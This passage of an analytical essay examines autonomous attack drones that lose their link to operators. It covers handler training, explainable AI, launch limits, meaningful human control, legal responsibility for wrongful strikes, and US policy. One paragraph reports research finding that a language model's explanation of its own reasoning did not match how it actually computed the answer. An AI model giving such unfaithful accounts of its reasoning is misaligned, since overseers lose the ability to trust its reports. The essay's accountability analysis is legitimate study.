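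A thousand drones with the same detector also share its weaknesses, so they can make the same mistake in many places, whereas one dog may panic at an explosion while another stays calm. Wood accepts that a failure in networked AI could spread across many weapons, and that a machine's mistake is more often a sign of a wider fault than an animal's is.

Animals released as weapons have also caused trouble. In the Second World War the Soviet army trained dogs to run under German tanks with explosives on their backs. According to widely repeated accounts, which are hard to verify in detail, the trainers had used stationary Soviet tanks. In battle, some dogs fled the gunfire back to their own trenches, and others ran toward the familiar smell of Soviet fuel. If these accounts are right, the handlers knew their dogs well but had trained them in the wrong conditions, and could do little once the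 dogs were out of reach.

### Humans as handlers

Wood wants armies to control opaque machines the way handlers control military dogs. A handler needs to know what the dog can do, what distracts it and when it should stay on the leash, but not how its brain works. Wood calls this the "humans-as-handlers" approach and applies it to the whole life of a system.

Handlers would join while the machine is still being trained. They would learn what data the developers use, watch the program make mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, a handler would judge whether the machine suits the place and the task, and would halt an attack that seemed too dangerous. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find faults and have a say in retraining. Wood observes that nobody can simply buy a trained dog and expect it to obey, and thinks armies make a similar mistake when they treat a finished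 AI system as something they can just hand out.

#### When handler and machine cannot communicate

A dog handler keeps learning from the dog's behaviour during the task, and can call it back if it hesitates or pulls towards something. The handler of a drone with no communication link can't observe or recall it after launch. A handler who has seen the detector mistake tractors for rocket launchers can still refuse to send the drone over farmland in harvest season, so the proposal improves the decision to launch but gives the handler no control afterwards.

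The handler of a one-way drone also never sees how the flight went, so handlers can become familiar with the program only through training and tests. The trials on piloted drones suggested earlier for developers would help handlers too, because they could watch those flights and learn how the program behaves without letting it attack anything.

A handler who learns how one drone behaves should be able to apply that knowledge to others with the same hardware and software, whereas a dog handler must start again with each new dog. Wood suggests pairing handlers with a program rather than a particular aircraft, partly so that they don't become too attached to a machine they may have to sacrifice. He cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

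#### When the software changes

Retraining a network, unlike teaching a dog a new command, may change how it behaves in situations unrelated to the reason for retraining. A handler who knew the old version may then be more dangerous than a newcomer, because she is confident it will behave in ways it no longer does.

Wood proposes involving handlers in retraining, which is sensible if updates come twice a year but hard to manage if they come every week. An army could at least check whether a handler's knowledge is still accurate by showing her 100 new scenes, asking where the updated program will go wrong, and then running the program on them. If she predicts the errors no better than someone who has never seen the program, her experience with the old version is no basis for a launch.

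Wood describes the approach as a sketch and reports no trial comparing handlers with ordinary operators. Without such a trial, the proposal is a plausible way to train people, but there is no proof that people trained this way can control the weapon.

### Explainable AI

Software that explains its outputs addresses the opacity of learned programs. If the explanations are in plain language, they also help users without technical training. Such software does not reduce secrecy unless the owner shares the explanations, and it does not address a drone's lack of communication in flight.

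DARPA ran the best-known research programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (Gunning et al., 2021) reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, so they might help people prevent mistaken attacks.

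An experiment with the wolf and husky program shows that a good explanation can reduce misplaced trust. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Marco Ribeiro and colleagues describe training the program badly on purpose. They showed ten of its classifications, eight of them correct, to 27 students who knew some machine learning. Ten of the students said they trusted the program, but only three still did after seeing which parts of each picture it had relied on.

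An explanation can look convincing and have little to do with how the program works. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly matter most to a network (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). Some highlighted much the same parts even after the researchers replaced the network's learned values with random ones. An operator who relied on such a method would learn very little about the detector, because the highlighting would mainly show the outlines in the image.

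Language models, which companies such as Scout AI now use to plan missions, can also give explanations that don't match how they reached their answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. The model's written explanation described the school method of carrying the one, but the model had actually combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. The researchers thought their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Methods have continued to develop, but a commander still can't treat a system's explanation of its plan as a record of how it arrived at that plan.

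Even a perfect explanation helps only if it reaches someone in time to act on it. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health* quotes a recommendation from the engineering association IEEE that learning weapons should be able to explain their reasoning to human operators. A drone without a communication link can't send an explanation to an operator, and unless someone recovers a recording, the explanation is lost when the drone is destroyed. These methods are therefore best used before launch, when a developer or handler can discover that the program relies on snow and decide not to use it in winter. Wood warns that explanations could also make handlers overconfident and less able to sense for themselves when something is wrong.

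*Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, separates several things that people mean by transparency: explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability. A developer can make a weapon more explainable without making it more reliable, and people near the target depend most on reliability.

### Limits set before launch

Commanders can also leave the program opaque and limit where and for how long the drone searches, what it may attack and how often.

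| Limit | What people can then predict | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Which places the drone can attack | It miscalculates its position, or civilians enter the area |
| Duration | How old the commander's information can become | The scene changes faster than expected |
| Target type | What kind of object should trigger an attack | The detector mistakes something else for it |
| Number of attacks | How many times one launch can strike | Every permitted strike hits the wrong target |

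Limiting the search area can be very effective. A commander who knows nothing about the network can make nearly all of the same detector's flags correct by moving the search from the valley to an area where half the vehicles are military. A time limit preserves the benefit, because a road that was clear of civilians ten minutes ago is more likely to be clear now than one that was clear nine hours ago.

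A runtime monitor can enforce limits on area and time without the detector. A false satellite signal may give a drone the wrong position, but its clock is harder to falsify. A limit on target type is weaker than either because, like the rules in Arkin's governor, it depends on the detector's labels.

Capping the number of attacks limits total harm but not the chance that a given attack hits the wrong target. A one-way drone can strike only once anyway, so a unit that launches 50 of them also needs a cap on launches. If two-thirds of the vehicles the drones flag as targets are civilian, and each drone attacks the first vehicle it flags, about 33 of the 50 strikes will hit civilian vehicles.

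Wood and Rebera recommend that people who only partly understand a system limit where and when they use it and follow cautious decision rules. They add that setting these limits requires some understanding of what mistakes the system makes and how serious they are, and that a commander who lacks this understanding should not use the system. That requirement is clearly right for a town, but over open sea with no ships nearby, it may be enough to know how far the drone can fly and how far its navigation can drift.

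They also want commanders to avoid opaque systems by default. They treat judgement as a resource that runs down with fatigue and overload, and would allow an opaque system only if a commander would otherwise exhaust that resource before making all the necessary decisions. Under this rule, a commander who delegated correctly would end the day with almost no judgement left. That is a questionable target, because the commander's next decision may also matter. The rule also leaves out the risk to civilians, since a tired commander may still make fewer mistakes than the machine. And it would give little support to removing a communications link merely because the enemy jams it.

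Limits on a weapon's use don't remove any of the four sources of opacity, but they reduce their consequences. They work best when the problem is that the weapon doesn't communicate in flight or that its learned program is complex, and a commander can set some of them with little technical knowledge. Secrecy can make limits ineffective. For example, if the manufacturer conceals that the navigation drifts by 200 metres, the commander can't know how wide a margin to leave around a school.

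### Ending the attack, or keeping the link

A drone that can't receive an order to stop can still stop by itself. *Self-deactivation* makes a weapon harmless when a component runs out, such as the battery that powers its fuse. *Self-destruction* uses an explosive charge, which is more dangerous over a town. Designers could set either to trigger if the drone reaches its time limit or loses track of its position.

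A 1996 protocol on landmines requires anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance to combine self-destruction with self-deactivation, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. A drone would need a limit of minutes rather than days. Such a limit partly makes up for the lack of communication, because nobody has to contact the drone to end its mission. But it can't prevent a mistake made before the deadline. The enemy can also recover software from a drone that lands intact, so an army has a reason to prefer self-destruction.

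One remedy is to keep the drone connected to its operator. Both armies do this on some drones with glass fibre, which jammers can't block. The fibre adds weight, can snag or break, and limits the range, so it won't replace every drone without an antenna. But it weakens the claim that, at short distances, jamming leaves no alternative to such drones.

An army can also decide what a weapon does when it loses its link to the operator. If a drone destroys itself on losing contact, as the Blaze does, losing contact can never count as permission to attack. When the drone is jammed, the army loses it, but anyone it would have hit by mistake is protected. Commanders may reject this trade-off when drones are scarce or the target is urgent, but no technical limit forces them to.

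Even with a communication link, other sources of opacity remain. The operator still needs usable information, enough training to interpret it and some warning when the system malfunctions. Boothby wants testers to check whether an AI system reliably notifies its operator when it isn't working as designed. On a drone without a link, an alarm can only trigger an automatic response, such as disarming the warhead.

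### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments want people to keep *meaningful human control* over weapons, but they disagree about what the phrase requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to make it precise enough for engineers to use by proposing two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if their belief would change with the facts. If a commander's reason for holding fire is that children are present, the system should detect children when they are there and not when they aren't, and act accordingly. The wolf program fails this test even when its answers are right, because they depend on whether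 there is snow in the picture.

*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects, but need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving.

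#### A drone without a link

A weapon without a communication link doesn't automatically violate either condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that an operator must approve each attack shortly before it happens, because people can exercise control from a distance and in advance. They also allow designers to change the surroundings instead of the machine. A self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists might be under control on a road closed to them, and a drone that can't recognise civilians might be under control over a stretch of sea without civilian ships.

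Such a drone would probably fail the tracking condition over a town. Suppose its commander wants to destroy a tank unless civilians are beside it. If a family walks up to the tank, the commander's reasons favour holding fire, but a drone that only matches images will still attack. It will also miss changes that no camera could show, such as a ceasefire announced after launch. An artillery shell can't respond to a ceasefire either, but it usually lands in under two minutes. The longer a drone searches, the more time there is for its commander's reasons to change.

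Tracking doesn't guarantee decent behaviour. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the law of war, and it does what he wants, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count it as being under meaningful human control, even though the attack is deliberately unlawful. In Zaporizhzhia, software that searched for propane tanks may have worked much as its planners intended until the drone failed to clear the apartment building. A commitment to meaningful human control therefore doesn't include a commitment to spare civilians.

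The tracing condition may be harder to meet than it sounds, because one person must satisfy both of its demands. Programmers may know that a detector fails in snow but think that its use is the commander's business. The commander may accept responsibility but overestimate the detector. Each meets only one demand, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that this leaves a gap in responsibility. They cite a former war crimes prosecutor, Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether staff could deactivate it immediately. Staff can't deactivate a drone that has no communication link, so all the necessary understanding has to be in place before launch. Wood's proposal is one way to give someone this understanding.

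In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) finds weak points in both conditions. When the moral reasons in a situation do not favour one action over another, it is unclear what a system that tracks them should do. A strike on a bridge with two civilians nearby may be such a case. A designer could make the drone hold fire in such cases, but that is a further moral choice, and the commander would need to know about it before launch.

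Tracing also does not specify what it means to understand a system. Kozlovski asks whether it is enough to know how the system typically behaves or whether someone must know its inner logic, and notes that the framework is deliberately vague so that it can fit different uses. For a drone without a link, knowing the typical behaviour is not enough, because nobody can intervene when the drone behaves differently. But nobody can fully understand the network either. A workable standard between the two would require the person who authorises the launch to predict where the drone is likely to go wrong, and to have predicted this correctly in tests of the version that is about to fly.

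## Who is responsible for harm done by a weapon nobody was watching?

Suppose an army sends a drone with no link to an operator to attack military vehicles in a district at the edge of a town. A major chose the district and ordered a soldier to launch the drone. The defence ministry bought the drone from a private company, where an engineer had trained its target detector. The detector labels an ambulance as an army truck, with a confidence score of 0.995, and the drone destroys the ambulance, killing its driver, a paramedic and a patient.

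The law of war protects ambulances. If the engineer had programmed the drone to target them, or the major had knowingly sent a weapon that could not tell ambulances from trucks into a busy town, a prosecutor would have a fairly simple case. In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) contrasts such easy cases with a hard one, in which a weapon does something that looks like a war crime although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Whether the ambulance case is easy or hard depends mostly on what the engineer and the major knew before the launch.

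### What a prosecutor must prove about the soldier

For most war crimes, a prosecutor must show that the accused acted *wilfully*, which usually means intentionally or recklessly. A reckless person accepts that harm may follow, without being certain that it will. Someone who never thought about the risk is negligent, which is normally not enough to convict.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, has a stricter general standard. Unless a provision sets a different standard, the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events". The court's appeal judges have described this level of knowledge as virtual certainty.

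Suppose the soldier knew from an accurate briefing that about one in 50 vehicles flagged in the district was civilian. He would probably be acquitted in The Hague, because he knew of a risk but a wrong strike was far from certain. A court that accepts recklessness would have to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, since every gunner accepts some risk of hitting the wrong thing. If he knew instead that two in three flagged vehicles were civilian, as in the valley described earlier, a wrong strike would have been the most likely result, and the case against him would be much stronger.

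He could still say that he never aimed at an ambulance. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected a similar defence from Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader who ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb in 1995. The rockets scattered bomblets and were too inaccurate at that range to hit a particular target. The judges treated their use against a city as an attack on its civilians. A prosecutor could argue the same about a detector that is usually wrong, but would find that argument much harder to make about one that is right 49 times in 50.

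### The major

The major gave the order, so a prosecutor could charge him directly. In the case of the Croatian general Tihomir Blaškić, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges required a person who gives an order to be aware of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime will follow. A one-in-50 risk probably falls short of that standard. But if the major orders 300 such launches, he can be more than 99 per cent sure that at least one drone will hit a civilian vehicle. Prosecutors usually charge particular attacks, and the law has no settled way of adding up small risks across a campaign.

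*Command responsibility* covers a different failure, in which a commander lets his troops commit crimes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander liable for crimes that forces under his effective control committed because he did not control them properly. He must have known, or "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", that they were committing or about to commit the crimes. He must also have failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or to report them for investigation.

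This fits the ambulance case badly, because it requires an underlying crime. A drone can't commit one, and if the soldier lacked the required intent, he didn't either. The major couldn't recall the drone, and Crootof also doubts that a commander can have effective control over an autonomous weapon, because the commander can't punish it and may be unable to prevent what he couldn't foresee.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) points out that an autonomous system may produce no information that would warn its commander before harm occurs. The judges in *Blaškić* refused to convict commanders for negligently failing to find out about crimes. They required that information putting the commander on notice was actually available to him. Article 28 of the Rome Statute is broader, and pre-trial judges at the International Criminal Court have read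 its phrase "should have known" as a duty to inquire.

Human Rights Watch has asked, in a passage Crootof quotes, whether an unlawful act by one robot would put commanders on notice about others of the same model. It should for drones that run the same detector. If one destroys an ambulance, the commander has good reason to stop launching the others. But a drone without a link sends back no report, so the commander may not learn of the mistake unless somebody goes to look. A rule that punishes only commanders who received a warning therefore gives them a reason not to check what their drones hit.

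Assaad and Dorsey write that command responsibility persists whatever the degree of autonomy. This is true of the commander's duties, which he can't hand over to a machine, but it doesn't mean a court could convict him every time the machine goes wrong.

Some lawyers would close this gap by making negligence a war crime. Crootof opposes this because criminal law exists to condemn moral wrongs, and she fears that convicting people for accidents would weaken an already fragile system. National law often goes further than international law. American military law punishes killings through culpable negligence, and Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow war crimes prosecutions for negligence. Depending on his country, the major might face a court martial even if he escapes an international court.

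### The engineer and the company

A prosecutor would have to show that the engineer wilfully contributed to a crime, not just that she trained a detector that made a mistake. If she told the ministry that the detector confuses ambulances with trucks, she largely left the decision to the people who used it anyway. If she hid test results that showed the confusion, the case against her is much stronger, but the prosecutor would still have to prove what she expected to happen.

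The lawyer Geoffrey Corn has proposed holding officials who buy a weapon responsible for foreseeable failures in its legal review and testing. This would cover a person who accepted 300 clean trials as proof of safety, whom the other charges do not cover. Crootof objects that this liability would be no different from criminal negligence.

A civil claim against the company does not require proof of criminal intent. Carmakers such as Volvo intend to accept full liability for accidents caused by their self-driving cars, which gives them a strong reason to make the cars safe. In an article from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, the philosopher Peter Asaro says weapons are different because "you don't really have liability in war." An army can sue its supplier over a bad product, he says, but the army's victims have almost no way to do so.

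In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, after its crew mistook the plane for a fighter. Relatives of the victims sued the US government and the makers of the ship's Aegis combat system. A US appeals court rejected both claims in 1992, partly because it held that the companies owed no duty of care to people the military directs force against in combat.

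Human Rights Watch (2015) concluded that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for people involved in using fully autonomous weapons. One practical worry is that the soldier, the major and the engineer would each blame the others. Crootof thinks this is manageable because courts regularly resolve such disputes. But courts need evidence, and most of it would be in military or company files.

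### The state

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state organ is the conduct of the state. An army is a state organ, so the attack is the state's conduct whether the major or the detector selected the ambulance. Malik and colleagues warn against relying instead on Article 8, which concerns groups outside the state and would require proof that the state controlled the particular operation.

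A claimant would still have to prove that the drone belonged to that state and that the attack broke international law. If the claimant proves both, the state owes full reparation, which may include compensation and an apology. But the state might reply that it took every feasible precaution and made an honest mistake. Lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake breaks the rule against attacking civilians. If it doesn't, nobody owes the families anything. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), a later article with the same title, calls this a gap built into the law of war, under which no entity is liable for lawful, unintended harm, however many civilians suffer it.

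Even a strong claim needs a court with the power to hear it. Iran took the airliner case to the International Court of Justice, but the United States disputed the court's jurisdiction. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting fault, and the navy never publicly punished anyone. The *Vincennes* crew had been watching their screens, so having a human operator does not guarantee accountability either.

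### War torts

Crootof finds the settlement hopeful. Because the United States had offered money soon after the attack, she suspects that states resist moral blame more than they resist paying. In domestic law, a *tort* is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation, often without showing that anyone behaved wickedly. Her 2016 article proposes an equivalent for war, the *war tort*, which would be a serious violation of the law of war for which the state must pay, whether or not anyone committed a crime. She also argues for strict liability, under which victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The major could still face prosecution if he had been reckless, because the same attack can be both a crime and a war tort.

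The payments might also make armies more careful. Suppose the compensation is $200,000 for each death and one strike in 50 kills three civilians. The expected cost is then $600,000 divided by 50, or $12,000 a strike. That is more than many small attack drones cost, so an army would have a financial reason to buy a better detector or attach a glass fibre. But if only one family in ten could prove whose drone it was, the expected cost would fall to $1,200, so an army could save money by leaving no evidence.

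A rich state might treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians. Crootof partly meets this objection by keeping criminal law for intentional and reckless attacks, but a state could still decide that it could afford a certain number of accidents. A bigger obstacle is getting governments to accept the system. She notes that states have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, and few have entered into force. Governments at war have even less reason to accept liability.

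### The responsibility gap and its critics

Philosophers have asked whether anyone would *deserve* the blame. Traditionally, a machine's maker or operator is responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that this is fair only if they can predict its behaviour, and that they can't if the machine learns. He concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

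In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war by imagining an intelligent aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Its programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong people, and a machine that learns from experience will in any case make choices they did not foresee. Its commander didn't control the decision to bomb. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who can act independently but isn't fully responsible for his actions or fully under his commander's control.

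The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons are unethical because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. He says that killing people when nobody can answer for it treats them "like vermin". Armies could decide always to blame the commander, but then they would sometimes punish officers for things they couldn't control.

The drone that hit the ambulance is much simpler than Sparrow's aircraft and has no reasons of its own. Such a drone usually stops learning before launch, so its makers can test the exact program that will fly, though the tests may miss something. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of his time resembled long-range artillery. An officer who fires a shell accepts the risk that it will land in the wrong place and remains responsible for firing it.

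This comparison supports the most persuasive reply to the responsibility gap, which is that people who use an unpredictable weapon are responsible for that choice. Imagine two majors who launch identical drones. One asks how often the detector mistakes ambulances for trucks, and keeps the drone away from the hospital road. The other doesn't ask. If both drones hit ambulances, the second major is more to blame, and he would have been just as careless if his drone had hit a tank. Sparrow is right that it would be unfair to treat either major as if he had chosen to kill a paramedic, but it is fair to hold both responsible for the risk they took.

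In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that armies already share responsibility through the chain of command. An artillery strike may involve an observer, an intelligence officer, a gunner and a commander, and each answers for a part of it. Similarly, the engineer could answer for the detector, the testers for their approval and the major for the district. Sharing responsibility this way works well for discipline and for learning from mistakes. It helps a prosecutor less, because slight carelessness by several people does not show that any of them acted wilfully.

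*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a gap wouldn't necessarily be a problem. Whether a gap is a problem for the families depends on its kind. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish a gap in culpability, where nobody deserves blame, from gaps in accountability, where nobody can or must explain what happened. If everyone involved took reasonable precautions, the families may have to accept that nobody is to blame, but the army still owes them an explanation.

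### Missing responsibility and missing evidence

Suppose the major had read a report that the detector mistook one ambulance in five for a truck, then deleted the report and launched the drone anyway. He would be responsible, but a court might never find out. Now suppose instead that everyone had tested the drone carefully, the army had kept and published every record, and the failure still surprised them all. The evidence would be complete, but nobody would be guilty of a crime. Better records would help in the first case, but only something like war torts would help the families in the second.

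Without records, outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart. Opacity is therefore harmful mainly because it hides what people could have foreseen, as well as what happened in the last seconds.

| Person or body | Fact in dispute | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier | What he knew about the risk | The unit's launch briefing |
| Major | Which error rates and earlier mistakes he had seen | Test summaries and strike reports at headquarters |
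| Engineer | Whether she knew that ambulances were a weakness | The company's test results and messages |
| Company | What it told the buyer | The contract and manual |
| State | Whether it launched the drone and took feasible precautions | The wreckage, and the ministry's approval file |

Apart from the wreckage, nearly everything in the right-hand column belongs to people whose interests it could harm. Even a module as readable as the one from Zaporizhzhia could not show what the officer behind the launch had been told.

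Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* makes the more sweeping claim that AI targeting leaves courts unable to examine the reason for an attack, because none is stated. This is a serious problem if a commander can say only that the program recommended the target. But a court could try the major without knowing why the network produced a score of 0.995. It would need to know how often such scores are wrong and whether he knew, and ordinary documents could show that.

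A court can also hold ignorance against the attacker. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the law requires attackers to foresee the effects of their weapons well enough to limit them. Using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate would then be illegal even if no civilians were harmed. The briefing covers AI that advises people, not autonomous weapons, but the duties it relies on apply to any attack. On this view, an army that cannot say how its drone would behave around ambulances has admitted that the state broke the law, but not that the major committed a crime.

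Courts have sometimes eased the burden of proof when one side holds the evidence. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it found that Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. The judges allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference because Albania controlled the area where the evidence would be. A future tribunal could reason similarly about a state that keeps no records of its drone launches, though it would first have to establish that the drone belonged to that state.

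### Telling the legislature

Another remedy is to create a record before anyone has a reason to hide it. Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a parliamentary oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising autonomous offensive cyber weapons, which are programs that attack computer systems and might damage civilian infrastructure. The proposal doesn't cover defensive tools or drones, though a legislature could adapt the idea.

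In the notice, the government would confirm that it had established internally which unit deployed the system and who commanded the deployment, and that someone had assessed proportionality. It would also identify the range of targets and the foreseeable harm to civilians. The government could withhold the classified evidence behind these statements, but the committee could question the reviewers in private. Malik and colleagues think written assurances are easy to invent and consistent false testimony is much harder to keep up, though they know of no direct test of this. After questioning the reviewers, the committee would publish a finding with the secrets removed.

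In the ambulance case, a notice might show that the ministry had listed confusion with medical vehicles as a foreseeable risk, or that nobody had considered it. Either would help an investigator. A separate notice for every drone would be impractical, since an army that launches 50 a day would launch 150 within the 72 hours. It would make more sense to notify the committee when the army approves a version of the software for a particular area.

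A country could adopt the duty through domestic law, without a treaty, but it would bind only that country's government. The committee's finding would carry no criminal penalty. It would be of little use where the legislature cannot question the military, and Malik and colleagues say that no Chinese institution has a comparable mandate.

Even among the six democracies whose oversight systems Malik and colleagues examined, at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. Britain's committee generally can't examine an ongoing operation, and Australian law bars its committee from examining particular operations. The possible exception is the US Congress, whose intelligence committees receive reports on covert action, though military cyber operations are reported separately in quarterly briefings. These are the group's own readings of the statutes. Three separate runs of a language model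 agreed on the main result, but the group accepts that this doesn't replace a second human reviewer.

Malik and colleagues would borrow a rule from Canada, where a minister can delay a review of an ongoing operation but must give reasons, and the delay ends when the operation does. They would add a duty to hand over the record at the start. They concede that if this duty applied only after an internal finding about who was in command, officials could avoid it by never making the finding, so they would attach it to the authorisation instead. That removes one way to avoid the duty, but a committee that doesn't know a secret programme exists still can't tell that anything is missing.

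## What do current laws and policies require?

No treaty in force requires an army to keep a radio link to a weapon after launch, or to understand how a neural network reaches its results. But the law of war restricts how attackers may use any weapon, and some governments have added their own policies. The two questions that matter for each rule are whether it allows people to use a weapon that nobody can supervise after launch, and whether it requires them to understand how the weapon will behave.

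### The law of war

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to an autonomous weapon as they do to a rifle. The main treaty setting out these duties is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which more than 170 states have joined. Its Article 51 bans attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the treaty requires. A commander who can't say what a drone will attack in a town can't limit its effects there, so sending it would be unlawful, though using the same drone over open sea might be lawful. The law therefore requires some understanding of how a weapon will behave, and more where civilians are present.

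Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one. If nobody can see the drone's camera feed, the mistake may not become apparent to anyone, and an army could argue that the duty never arose. But the same article requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when they choose a weapon. A commander who could have used a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable in a town would find it hard to justify using one with no link at all. If no link would work there, he still has to consider other weapons, or not attacking.

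The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines deals directly with weapons that have left human control. It bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them, and it bans torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target. The governments that wrote it accepted that some weapons would be beyond anyone's control, but they limited how long those weapons could remain dangerous. The convention doesn't cover drones, but a new treaty could set a similar time limit for them.

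#### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewer considers the weapon as the army expects to use it and need not foresee every misuse. Approval of a drone for attacking warships is therefore little evidence that it could lawfully be used over a market town. If the drone has no communication link, a careful reviewer would want error rates measured in the area where it will be used, because nobody can correct its mistakes.

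The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded governments in March that these reviews are a legal obligation, which is true for states that have joined the protocol. The United States has not joined, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, so outsiders usually can't tell how thorough a review was or whether it happened.

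Frequent software updates make legal reviews of weapons harder. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews advises states to review modified weapons as well as new ones. A unit that retrains its detector every week would need 52 reviews a year unless someone decided which changes were too minor to review. Removing a drone's modem shouldn't count as minor, even if its software stays the same, because a reviewer may have approved the drone assuming an operator could stop it.

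### The American directive

The current version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government says the meaning of "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the situation. According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment here means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. People can make all of those decisions before launch.

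The directive is stricter about knowing what the weapon will do. Testers must check that it works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input, though a drone without a link can only stop. Operators must receive training in the functions, capabilities and limits of the weapon's autonomy. If machine learning or anything else changes how the system operates, testers must evaluate it again. A crew could satisfy these rules by knowing how the weapon behaves, without being able to explain its neural network.

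The original 2012 version of the directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if the communications link failed or weakened, the weapon would not select any targets beyond those an authorised person had already chosen. This sensibly guards against a drone becoming autonomous because somebody jammed it. But the rule covered only semi-autonomous weapons, and an army that wants a drone to pick its own targets without a link can seek approval for an autonomous one.

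That approval requires three senior officials to agree before formal development begins and three to agree before the weapon reaches troops. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive review in cases of "urgent military need". By law, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver and report every year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

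#### What changed in 2026

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that a January Pentagon memo "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. But the Congressional Research Service still listed the requirement in late March, and AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) described it in June as part of the current directive. The memo probably changed the Pentagon's priorities without changing this rule.

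President Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to change the directive. It also requires a review every year after that, according to CSIS. Public sources don't make clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. In the targeting doctrine it revised in April, the military warned that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them.

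Some campaigners want Congress to write a minimum level of human involvement into law so that a defence secretary couldn't remove it. ARI proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. Nobody could make that decision for a drone without a communications link, so an army would need a waiver for every such drone. ARI recognises the difficulty, calling lost communications both the strongest military case for autonomy and the situation where a fatal error is most likely, because no person is there to prevent it.

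### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American company Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sought assurances that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful purposes. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect military systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Human Rights Watch reports that the Pentagon then signed an agreement with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI that allows "any lawful use".

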